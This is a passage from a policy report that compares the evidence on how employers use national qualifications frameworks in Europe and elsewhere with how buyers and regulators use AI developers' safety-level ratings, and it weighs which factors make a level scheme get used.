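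Allais (2011) pointed out in *National Qualifications Frameworks*, a shorter briefing on the same study, that nearly all the countries with older frameworks had many qualifications that nobody had ever used. The briefing also reports that employers tended to see frameworks as the work of educators, while educators tended to see them as the work of industry. Researchers in Bangladesh, Lithuania, Sri Lanka and Turkey argued that more employers would take part if they had more information. Allais doubted this, because the frameworks were supposed to be designed around employers' needs.

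The study had limits. The teams had less than a year, and several of the frameworks were too new to have had much effect. Allais concedes that the researchers may have missed evidence. They also tended to interview the experts who had built the frameworks, reasoning that other people didn't know enough to comment. This should have made the findings more favourable to the frameworks. If even the designers can't point to an employer who finds qualifications easier to use, few such employers probably exist.

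### The six-country study and the French exception

Seven years later the ILO published a narrower study, *Labour market impact of National Qualification Frameworks in six countries* (Allais, 2017), which concentrated on employers. Allais set out to learn how employers fill vacancies, whether they know about the framework when they do so, and what happens to people who hold the qualifications. Her team returned to Sri Lanka and Tunisia and added Belize, France, Ireland and Jamaica, which had longer-established systems. They combined published documents with interviews in each country. The systems were too different for a common set of indicators, and there was very little quantitative evidence to collect. Allais says that the study does not have clear and unambiguous findings.

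Some of the negative results were easy to reach. Belize and Jamaica belong to a regional scheme, the Caribbean Vocational Qualifications, which was meant to help workers move between countries. Most countries in the region didn't use the qualifications, so the scheme could hardly have done much for mobility. Tunisia had barely developed its framework in five years of political upheaval, so the framework is unlikely to have created the relationship Allais saw there, to some extent, between qualification levels and work. In Sri Lanka the government was trying to link levels to jobs in the public sector, where it is the employer.

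Of the six countries, only France had clear links between qualifications and work. Its framework, the National Register for Professional Certificates, covered qualifications with a vocational or professional purpose. France also had the most regulated labour market and the widest collective bargaining, in which unions and employers negotiate terms for a whole industry. Unions took part in the French framework, but Allais found little sign of union involvement in the other five.

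Where a collective agreement ties a pay grade to a certificate, an employer has to know which certificate a new employee holds to work out their pay. An employer with no interest in the framework would still be using it. Cedefop reported that French workers can use registered qualifications to prove their competence and to move between jobs.

The register is only part of the reason for this. Allais describes the French framework as codifying relationships that were already reasonably good. Employers, unions and colleges had worked out over many years which qualifications counted for which jobs, and the register recorded what they had agreed. A country that copied the register without such agreements would probably get a well-organised list of qualifications that was used less than the French one.

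Ireland is the more worrying case for supporters. It was one of only three European countries with a framework before 2005, along with France and the United Kingdom, and its framework covers all types of education. Yet Allais did not find the same clear relationship with work there. The same person led both ILO studies, so they are not fully independent, but the later one used a different sample, focused directly on hiring, and found much the same thing.

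### The European Commission's evaluation

In 2024 the European Commission was much more positive, judging the EU's 2017 recommendation on the European framework successful "to a large extent". The recommendation had asked countries to keep their links to the framework up to date, print levels on certificates and encourage employers' organisations and others to use them.

An outside contractor did most of the research. It ran an online survey that drew 122 responses, and interviewed or held group discussions with 131 people in 15 countries. The Commission also held a public consultation that drew 267 responses. In the online survey, 83 per cent agreed the framework had made qualifications more transparent and easier to compare and carry across borders, but only 46 per cent agreed it had made people more employable.

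Public authorities and other bodies that work with qualifications made up 65 per cent of the survey's respondents. Only 22 of the 122 responses came from representatives of the people the framework is meant to benefit, such as workers, learners and employers. The 83 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that officials find the framework helpful, but rather weak evidence that other groups do.

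The most informative figures come from Europass, the EU's website for CVs and qualifications. Of 1,557 people with qualifications who answered a question there, 33 per cent said they knew the European level of their qualification. Of 392 employers who assess CVs, 53 per cent said they knew the levels. These figures are probably higher than those for the general population, because visitors to Europass were already looking for a European tool and the site includes the levels in all its documents. Employers who know the levels also don't necessarily use them when hiring.

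The Commission's findings on employers are not entirely consistent. It reports that interviewees in Denmark, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands and Slovenia confirmed that awareness of the national framework was high among educational institutions and employers, but it concludes that companies' awareness of the European framework is limited. Both could be true, since an Irish employer might know the Irish levels but not how they correspond to the European ones. But Cedefop's respondents generally rated companies' awareness of their own national frameworks as low or moderate too, so the Commission's more favourable finding may reflect who was interviewed.

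### Why the effect is hard to measure

Showing that a framework changed how employers hire requires knowing how they hired before it existed. The Commission had no figures for awareness in 2017, the starting point of its evaluation. It relied instead on a 2013 assessment that had found visibility relatively low, so any claim that awareness has since risen compares a figure with a qualitative judgement.

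A before-and-after comparison wouldn't be enough to show that the frameworks had an effect. The EU's employment rate rose from 70.9 to 74.6 per cent over the Commission's evaluation period, and more countries printed levels on their certificates during the same years. This is not good evidence that the certificates raised employment, and the Commission says its evidence does not establish any direct effect on employability, mobility or social integration. Pevec Grm and Bjørnåvold raise the same difficulty about the frameworks in general, which governments introduced alongside many other reforms to schools, training and careers advice.

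Researchers could test directly whether the level affects recruitment decisions, without relying on opinions of the framework, by sending employers pairs of similar applications with the level printed on only one. If employers replied to both equally often, the level probably made no difference.

Most of the evidence depends on such opinions, and many of them come from people with a stake in the answer. The Commission evaluated its own policy. Cedefop both surveys countries' frameworks and helps to develop them, and its experts were available to advise the group that steered the Commission's evaluation. This doesn't mean that anyone was dishonest, and both organisations publish unflattering results, but having a stake in the answer tends to produce generous judgements where the evidence is thin. For instance, the Commission concluded that the benefits clearly outweigh the costs, although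 it could not give the benefits a monetary value and between 35 and 48 per cent of survey respondents couldn't say how the two compared.

In 2010 the ILO took more care to find researchers who knew a country's training system but had not helped to develop or run its framework. Their findings were far less favourable than the Commission's. Some of the difference must come from the years between the two sets of findings and from the choice of countries, which included several with weak institutions and very new frameworks. The two bodies also asked about different things. The Commission gave much credit for carrying out the recommendation, such as completing a report or connecting a database, whereas the ILO's researchers asked what had changed for people who had to use the qualifications.

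The evidence on AI levels has much the same weakness, because developers mostly write their own accounts of whether a level affected a decision. But these accounts are easier to check, because a developer makes only a small number of important decisions about each model. A determined auditor could read the file on every one, which would be impossible for every job application in Europe.

### Whether it is too early to judge

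Defenders of qualifications frameworks reply that the frameworks take a long time to show results. Girma Agune, who headed the ILO's skills branch, wrote in his foreword to the 2017 study that benefits do accrue but need "a very long timeframe". Pevec Grm and Bjørnåvold similarly attribute the lack of evidence to the frameworks' short history, since most European countries built theirs only after 2008.

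Denmark and Lithuania were the first countries to print levels on their vocational certificates, in 2012. A Danish electrician who qualified in 2011 has a certificate without a level and may still be working in the 2050s. Employers have little reason to learn a scale that doesn't appear on most applicants' certificates, so they might largely overlook even a well-designed framework for a couple of decades.

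In Cedefop's figures, the number of countries reporting use in recruitment rose from 15 in 2022 to 18 in 2024. At that rate, all 37 linked countries would report it by about 2037. But two surveys are a poor basis for a forecast, and some of the increase may have come from the growth of the European process from 38 countries to 41. The count would also still include countries where hardly any employers used the levels.

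The argument that frameworks need more time is weaker for the countries that adopted them first. England, Wales and Northern Ireland launched their national vocational qualifications in 1987, and New Zealand, Australia and South Africa had frameworks well before most of Europe. In 2010, the ILO's researchers still found little evidence that employers in most of these places had benefited. Scotland and France did better, and both had decades of gradual reform behind them, but so had some of the countries that did worse. Time seems necessary but not enough. Supporters would have a stronger case if they said how long a framework should have before it can be judged a failure.

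AI developers could make the same argument, since the first frontier safety framework was published only in September 2023, but it would suit them less well. Europe has had the same eight levels since 2008, and the European Commission found no need to change their number or their descriptors. An employer who learned them fifteen years ago can still use them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, so a bank that took as long as employers have to learn the levels would be learning definitions Anthropic had long since replaced.

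## What makes a level scheme get used

European employers have had the same eight qualification levels since 2008, and most of them probably ignore them. So the fact that AI companies define their levels differently and revise them often can't fully explain why outsiders ignore AI levels. In *What is the evidence for the impact of National Qualifications Frameworks?*, Raffe (2013) looked for the conditions under which a framework changes what people do. Raffe, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, drew heavily on the ILO's sixteen-country study and added evidence from France and Ireland, which that study had left out.

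### Seven processes and three types of framework

Raffe found seven processes by which governments expect a qualifications framework to bring about change.

| Process | What governments expect | What Raffe found |
|---|---|---|
| Common language | Everyone describes qualifications in the same terms | Among the most consistently effective, if the terms are simple and consistent |
| Stakeholder engagement | Colleges, employers and unions coordinate their work | Little independent evidence |
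| Regulation | Qualifications have to meet set requirements | Among the most consistently effective |
| Quality assurance | Checks raise standards and make them more even | Among the most consistently effective, though evidence on learning itself is weak |
| Unitisation | Learners combine and transfer small units of study | Little evidence, and some harm from fragmented courses |
| Transparent qualifications | Each certificate makes clear what its holder can do | Limited evidence, and the opposite effect in many countries |
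| Cultural change | Teaching centres on learners and outcomes | Slow, and mostly confined to policymakers |

Even the effective processes rarely worked alone. Raffe concluded that a framework mostly supplies tools, which people use only if the framework or another policy rewards or requires it. For example, many frameworks let people get credit for skills they learned at work, but few people have claimed it except in France, where regulations enforce the procedure and institutions have the resources to run it. Similarly, putting a vocational certificate at the same level as an academic one doesn't make learners value them equally, though it might if the vocational certificate also gave them the right to enter university.

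Raffe also sorted frameworks by their strategy for change. Scotland has a communications framework, which describes existing qualifications in common terms and leaves colleges and others to use the description. Ireland has a reforming framework, which also starts from existing qualifications but adds legal requirements and tries to fill gaps. South Africa's original framework was transformational, meaning that its designers specified the qualifications they wanted in a future system without referring to existing courses.

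Scotland and Ireland can claim about equal success. Scotland's common language could become more useful over time, because later reforms adopted it and so gained some coherence. Ireland relied more on compulsion, for example by requiring further education qualifications to fit a new Common Awards System. Raffe judges that such requirements mattered more than clearer certificates or cultural change.

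The more ambitious designs did worse. South Africa's designers tried to describe learning outcomes precisely enough that anyone could tell what a certificate holder knew, and kept having to add more detail. New Zealand built its framework from small "unit standards", which the universities rejected. There was little evidence that employers trusted the new qualifications more than the old ones, and the unit standards covered far fewer qualifications than planned. Anthropic's first policy resembled these designs in planning safeguards for models that did not yet exist, an approach the company later dropped as too rigid.

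Raffe cautions that much of Scotland's success came from schemes for particular sectors, some of them transformational, and that he could not clearly distinguish processes that work from those that don't. His review is more useful for suggesting which factors to look for than for measuring how much each contributes.

### Legal or funding consequences

People have a reason to look up a level when it affects money or legal duties. Cedefop reports that learners are considerably more aware of a framework, and use it considerably more, when the government uses it to decide which courses to fund. It gives France, Ireland, Croatia and the Netherlands as examples.

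The Dutch volume of Cedefop's *European Inventory of NQFs 2024* describes one such rule. Under a scheme called STAP, adults could get up to €1,000 a year for training, and a private provider could qualify by getting its courses into the national framework. The provider first had to pass an organisational check, which costs €1,000 to €2,400 and is valid for six years, and then pay a fee for each qualification. Three extra learners with the full subsidy would bring in enough to cover the most expensive check, so providers had a financial reason to apply.

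It is harder to tell how many providers applied because of the subsidy. According to Cedefop's *NQF state of play*, the framework contained 207 qualifications from outside the state system in February 2023 and 279 two years later. But the Netherlands had also relaxed its rules to admit smaller qualifications and given the framework a firmer basis in law. Either change could have attracted applications without any subsidy.

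In Croatia, vouchers pay the full cost of adult courses built on the standards of the national qualifications framework. The Croatian volume of Cedefop's *European Inventory of NQFs 2024* counts 204 institutions offering 1,559 such courses in September 2024. The *Croatian Qualifications Framework Register*, from Croatia's agency for higher education (ASHE), confirms that universities' short courses must also match these standards to get voucher funding. However, since February 2023 adult education institutions have been allowed to offer only courses based on the standards, so they would have had to use the framework even without vouchers.

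These rules make governments and course providers use the framework, but a learner who picks a free course may never notice its level, and so would not count as a user under the four-question test. Cedefop also doesn't say how much awareness and use increased. The evidence of use is therefore good for providers, fair for learners and almost absent for employers.

AI developers show a similar pattern. In all five of their decisions that counted as use, the company had committed in advance to act on the level. This evidence is partly circular, because such a commitment was one of the signs used to judge that the level mattered. Better evidence is that OpenAI added safeguards because of its own ratings, while the ratings had no known effect on federal officials or purchasing clauses, for which no rules mentioned the ratings.

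A formal rule may not be enough to get a level scheme used. Sri Lanka officially requires its civil service to hire people with national vocational qualifications and to link their grade to their qualification level. *Labour market outcomes of national qualifications frameworks in six countries* (Allais, 2016), an article on the ILO's later study, reports that the extent to which this happens remains unknown. Raffe adds that regulation can steer a system but can't create the teachers or institutions it needs. Similarly, a law that required regulators to act on AI levels would achieve little if they had nobody who could test a model.

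### Procurement, liability or licensing

A procurement rule would be the closest AI equivalent of the Dutch subsidy, because in both cases a government decides what its money can buy. A government could let its agencies buy a frontier model only if the developer had reported the model's level under set definitions, and could require extra controls above a certain level. A purchasing officer would then have to look up the level before signing, and the contract would depend on it. An agency could add such a rule to a tender without new legislation.

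The rule would probably influence developers more than private buyers. If it worked like the European funding rules, it would produce more ratings without giving a bank any reason to read them. Some banks might copy the government's contract terms, but others wouldn't. A developer could also choose not to sell to the government. Anthropic lost its federal business in a dispute over terms of use and still listed on the stock market later that year.

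Liability could influence private buyers more directly. If courts made a company pay higher damages because it had ignored a Critical rating, its lawyers and insurers would start reading ratings. California's SB 813 is a small step in this direction, but it gives legal weight to a developer's audit rather than to the model's level or the customer's conduct. This incentive would also come only after someone had been harmed and a court had ruled. A court, like an insurer, would probably care more about what the customer had allowed the model to do than about the model's rating.

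Licensing would have the strongest effect. Allais argues that where anyone can enter an occupation, governments ask employers to write the standards and hope that they will value the certificates. In practice employers take part only occasionally, and the certificates tend to be too narrow and low-level for them to value. If the law restricts an occupation to licence holders, employers can't ignore the qualification. In Belize, the tourism board developed licences for tour guides and linked them to particular training programmes, with good results. But these programmes were outside the national framework, so the licence worked without the framework's levels.

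An AI licence could apply to developers, who would need approval to release a model at a certain level, or to customers, who would need approval to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something like the second through their access programmes, where they decide which customers qualify. If a government issued the licences, a hospital would legally need one to use a model above a certain level, so it would have to know the model's level.

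A government can also require licences without using levels, as the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For a licence to depend on a level, a public body would have to place models on a scale reliably, and regulators don't yet have good enough tests. A procurement rule is the more practical first step because it could start with levels that developers assign and outsiders check, though it would change what private buyers do much less than a licence would.

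### Fit with the user's decision

People are more likely to use a level if it gives them information they already need. An official who recognises foreign diplomas needs to know what a diploma is equivalent to, and can get a good but incomplete idea from its level. An employer wants to know whether an applicant can do a particular job, which is harder to judge from a level because one person with a level 6 qualification may have studied nursing and another accounting. This probably explains much of the difference between official use and use in recruitment.

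Allais found an exception in Ireland. Public-sector employers said they had struggled to make sense of the many lower-level qualifications, and that the framework helped them decide what a job required. A representative of private employers thought most Irish companies wouldn't know what the framework was. This evidence comes from only ten interviews in the country, so it is suggestive at best. But we would expect these answers if the framework helps employers who have to compare many unfamiliar certificates and is of little use to a company that hires from two colleges it knows well.

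France designed its levels around work from the start. Its 1969 grid defined levels by the positions staff held and then linked qualifications to them. Allais notes that the reasoning was circular, because officials defined levels of work by the education the work usually required. The grid succeeded anyway, apparently because employers and unions accepted it.

Developers wrote their levels to decide which safeguards a model needs, so the levels fit that decision much better than they fit a buyer's. The poor fit for buyers may be partly unavoidable. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five developers' frameworks with international risk standards and finds that the standards start from a system's intended purpose and setting, which the developer of a general-purpose model can know only in part.

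Toh and Jain propose rating each use of a model, which could make a scheme fit buyers better. But the more closely a level fits one customer's situation, the less informative it is for others. For example, a bank and a hospital might have different ratings for the same model and be unable to use each other's.

### A simple language shared between schemes

A shared language reduces the work of comparing things from different sources. Raffe considers that frameworks have demonstrated the potential of this process more clearly than that of any other, with evidence from Scotland, France and Australia. But a shared language is also easy to spoil. Ireland used inconsistent terms in different parts of its framework, and Wales had a national framework that overlapped with two UK-wide ones.

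AI levels lack a common meaning even within a single company. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the same tier in a framework means equal risk across subjects. High in biology and High in cybersecurity might mean very different chances of very different harms, so a buyer can't assume that OpenAI considers two models rated High equally dangerous.

One remedy is to define levels by the probability and severity of harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts meeting at Oxford favoured this where the evidence allows it. In the paper's illustration, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable, while an 85 per cent chance of fairly insignificant harm might also be acceptable. With levels defined this way, a developer could compare a cyber risk with a biological one, and a regulator could add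 up the risk from several companies.

But the numbers would only be as reliable as the estimates behind them. If a developer's honest estimate of the chance of serious harm ranged from 0.5 to 10 per cent, the model could fall on either side of the threshold. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that the error margins for some risks are unacceptably large, and recommend describing scenarios in those cases. Different companies might then describe different scenarios, which would bring back much of the original problem.

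The experience of European employers is good evidence that a shared language doesn't create demand by itself. Raffe found that the common language mainly helped colleges and other education providers talk to one another, and that learners and other outsiders understood it less well. A common AI scale might likewise be very useful to developers, auditors and regulators while most customers continued to ignore it.

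### Trust in whoever assigns the level

A level saves work only if its user can trust it without repeating the assessment. The Dutch framework builds that trust through several checks. A provider from outside the state system proposes a level for its own qualification, and two independent education experts examine the proposal. A separate commission then makes a recommendation, and a council that includes people from employment and education makes the final decision. The Education Inspectorate can fine anyone who misuses a level.

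Such procedures don't guarantee that outsiders will accept the result. Scotland and Ireland both have robust quality assurance, yet universities and employers there don't necessarily treat qualifications at the same level as comparable. Allais reports that Trinidad did not recognise the vocational qualifications that 13 Jamaicans held under a Caribbean regional scheme, although both countries belonged to it. Reorganisation can also damage trust. Ireland replaced awarding bodies that people had come to trust, and Allais concluded that rebuilding the trust would take time.

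AI developers both propose the level and make the final decision. Caputo and colleagues warn that competition pressures companies to cut corners, especially on the most capable systems, which also present the most risk. They expect outside auditors and government mandates to reduce the problem but not solve it, since companies may gain influence over auditors and regulators.

Companies don't always give their own models low ratings, and the precautionary ratings count in their favour. But a buyer would have trouble telling an honest low rating from a convenient one, because both would look the same in a system card.

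It is unclear how much distrust of the levels reduces their use. No buyer is known to have studied a developer's level and rejected it as unreliable, and most buyers may never have studied one at all. If so, independent assessment would improve the levels but not increase their use much. It would matter far more to a regulator, which would struggle to defend in court a decision based on the developer's own opinion.

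### Stability of definitions

People have to learn a scale before they can use it, and redefining it wastes some of that effort. The qualifications frameworks with the best record have changed slowly. France has kept largely the same system since the early 1970s, and Raffe found that the more successful frameworks started from existing qualifications and reformed them gradually.

But a level scheme can be too stable. Allais found that many Sri Lankan qualifications had not been updated since foreign donors stopped paying for the work. Keeping AI thresholds unchanged could do more harm, because models improve quickly. Astra, for instance, is already at the top level of OpenAI's scale.

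AI levels offer little direct evidence about whether stable definitions help a scheme get used, because no developer has kept its definitions unchanged long enough to see whether outsiders would start using them. Anthropic's frequent revisions must make its levels harder to use, but buyers might have ignored them even without the revisions.

A developer could reduce the conflict by separating the scale from the tests. The European framework has kept its eight descriptors while countries revised the links between their own levels and the European ones, and Cedefop counts 12 countries that had updated their reports by October 2025. A developer could likewise keep the description of High fixed, replace the tests whenever better ones appeared, and add a new top level when it needed one. Larger changes could follow a fixed schedule. ISO, the main international standards body, reviews its standards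 every five years, according to Ziosi and colleagues. That is probably too slow for AI, but with a fixed annual date, a bank would at least know when to reread the definitions.

### Involving the intended users

Employers who help write a scale should understand it better and get something closer to what they need. Official accounts emphasize this. In Cedefop's survey, 27 countries said their framework gave interested groups a way to work together, and 18 had permanent committees for this.

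Raffe found surprisingly little independent evidence that frameworks had increased such involvement much, or that it had done much good. He suggests that official reports may feature it so prominently because it makes a framework look legitimate. Employers were hard to engage even in Ireland and Scotland, and were usually active only in particular industries, such as construction. In some countries, frameworks reduced employers' influence by adding technical terms and procedures.

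Involvement may result from use as much as cause it. In France, the lowest national level is the first one that collective agreements protect. Unions have opposed adding the European scale's two lower levels because employers could use them to create low-paid jobs without that protection. In the Netherlands, vocational colleges wanted to move some qualifications from level 4 to level 5, and higher education institutions opposed it. These groups took part because they had something to lose if the level changed.

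Buyers currently have little to lose from a change in an AI level. The Oxford meeting brought together people from government, industry, universities and civil society, and Caputo and colleagues present tiers as a guide for developers, regulators and the public. Few banks seem likely to send someone to argue about the wording of a biological threshold, though more might if the threshold determined which models they could buy. Consultation would therefore probably work better after a government had proposed a rule than as a substitute for one.

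### Cost and competition

Even a useful scheme may take more work and money than it is worth to the people who have to operate it. Private course providers often have to rewrite their qualifications in terms of learning outcomes before they can join a national framework. Cedefop says that slow procedures and shortages of staff and money often hold back expansion. All 13 countries in the Caribbean's regional scheme officially adopted it in 2002, but only five had put the necessary training and assessment in place by the time of Allais's study. Some of the smaller countries could not afford to train or employ enough assessors.

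A higher level is expensive for an AI developer, and a competitor that sets its thresholds higher avoids the expense. The clauses about competitors in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are good evidence that competition affects how the companies design their schemes. It is less clear how often competition has changed the level they gave a particular model.

Using the levels takes buyers much less effort, but they also expect little benefit. A bank comparing three models would have to find the ratings in three long system cards, then read three frameworks to understand those ratings. A public register could reduce this to a few minutes' work. The number of European countries with a single database of this kind for qualifications rose from 21 to 28 between 2022 and 2024. The number reporting use in recruitment rose by only three in that time, so easy access alone may not increase use much.

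Competition can also encourage companies to use a level scheme. A Dutch training company has reason to join the framework if its rivals' courses get a subsidy and its own don't. A procurement rule could have the same effect on developers, but only if all of them had to use the same definitions. Otherwise the contract might go to the company with the most lenient scale.

### Where the comparison fails

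A college usually wants a high level for its courses because students value it, so the authorities have to guard against levels that are too high. An AI developer, by contrast, usually has reason to prefer a low level because a high one brings duties. A funding rule that rewards colleges for joining a qualifications framework therefore can't simply be copied for AI. An AI version would have to reward developers for accepting a credible assessment, whatever the resulting level.

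Qualification levels serve millions of learners and employers, and public rules usually govern how a qualification gets its level. AI levels, by contrast, come from a few companies that grade their own models and may revise the scale within months. Employers can also learn from experience whether people with a certain qualification do good work, but a bank can't check a biological rating this way because it concerns a catastrophe that everyone hopes will never happen.

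Developers' use of levels can change quickly because there are so few developers. If the European Commission and a few American states required common definitions, they could change the practice of almost every important Western developer within a year or two. European employers' use of qualification levels in recruitment is slower to change because many thousands of companies have to change their habits separately. The slow progress of qualifications frameworks is therefore a better guide to how fast buyers will adopt AI levels than to how fast regulators could make developers use them, since buyers are also numerous, as well as busy and mostly concerned with other things.

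The table gives a rough judgement of how strong the evidence in each field is that a factor increases use. A "weak" rating means the evidence is poor, and the factor could still be important.

| Factor | Evidence from qualifications | Evidence from AI levels |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or funding consequences | Strong for course providers, moderate for learners, weak for employers outside France | Moderate for developers, who acted on duties they had stated in advance; untested for buyers |
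| Fit with the user's decision | Moderate: officials use levels much more than recruiters do | Moderate: developers use levels to choose safeguards, while buyers look for other information |
| Simple shared language | Moderate within education, weak among employers | Weak: no common scale exists to test |
| Trust in whoever assigns the level | Weak to moderate: good checks have not always persuaded employers or universities | Weak: no known buyer rejected a level because it distrusted the developer |
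| Stable definitions | Moderate: the more successful frameworks changed gradually | Weak: no developer has kept its definitions fixed for long |
| Involvement of intended users | Weak, and possibly a result of use | Very weak: buyers have had little visible part in writing the levels |
| Low cost and favourable competition | Moderate: cost and lack of staff have slowed several frameworks | Moderate for developers, weak for buyers |
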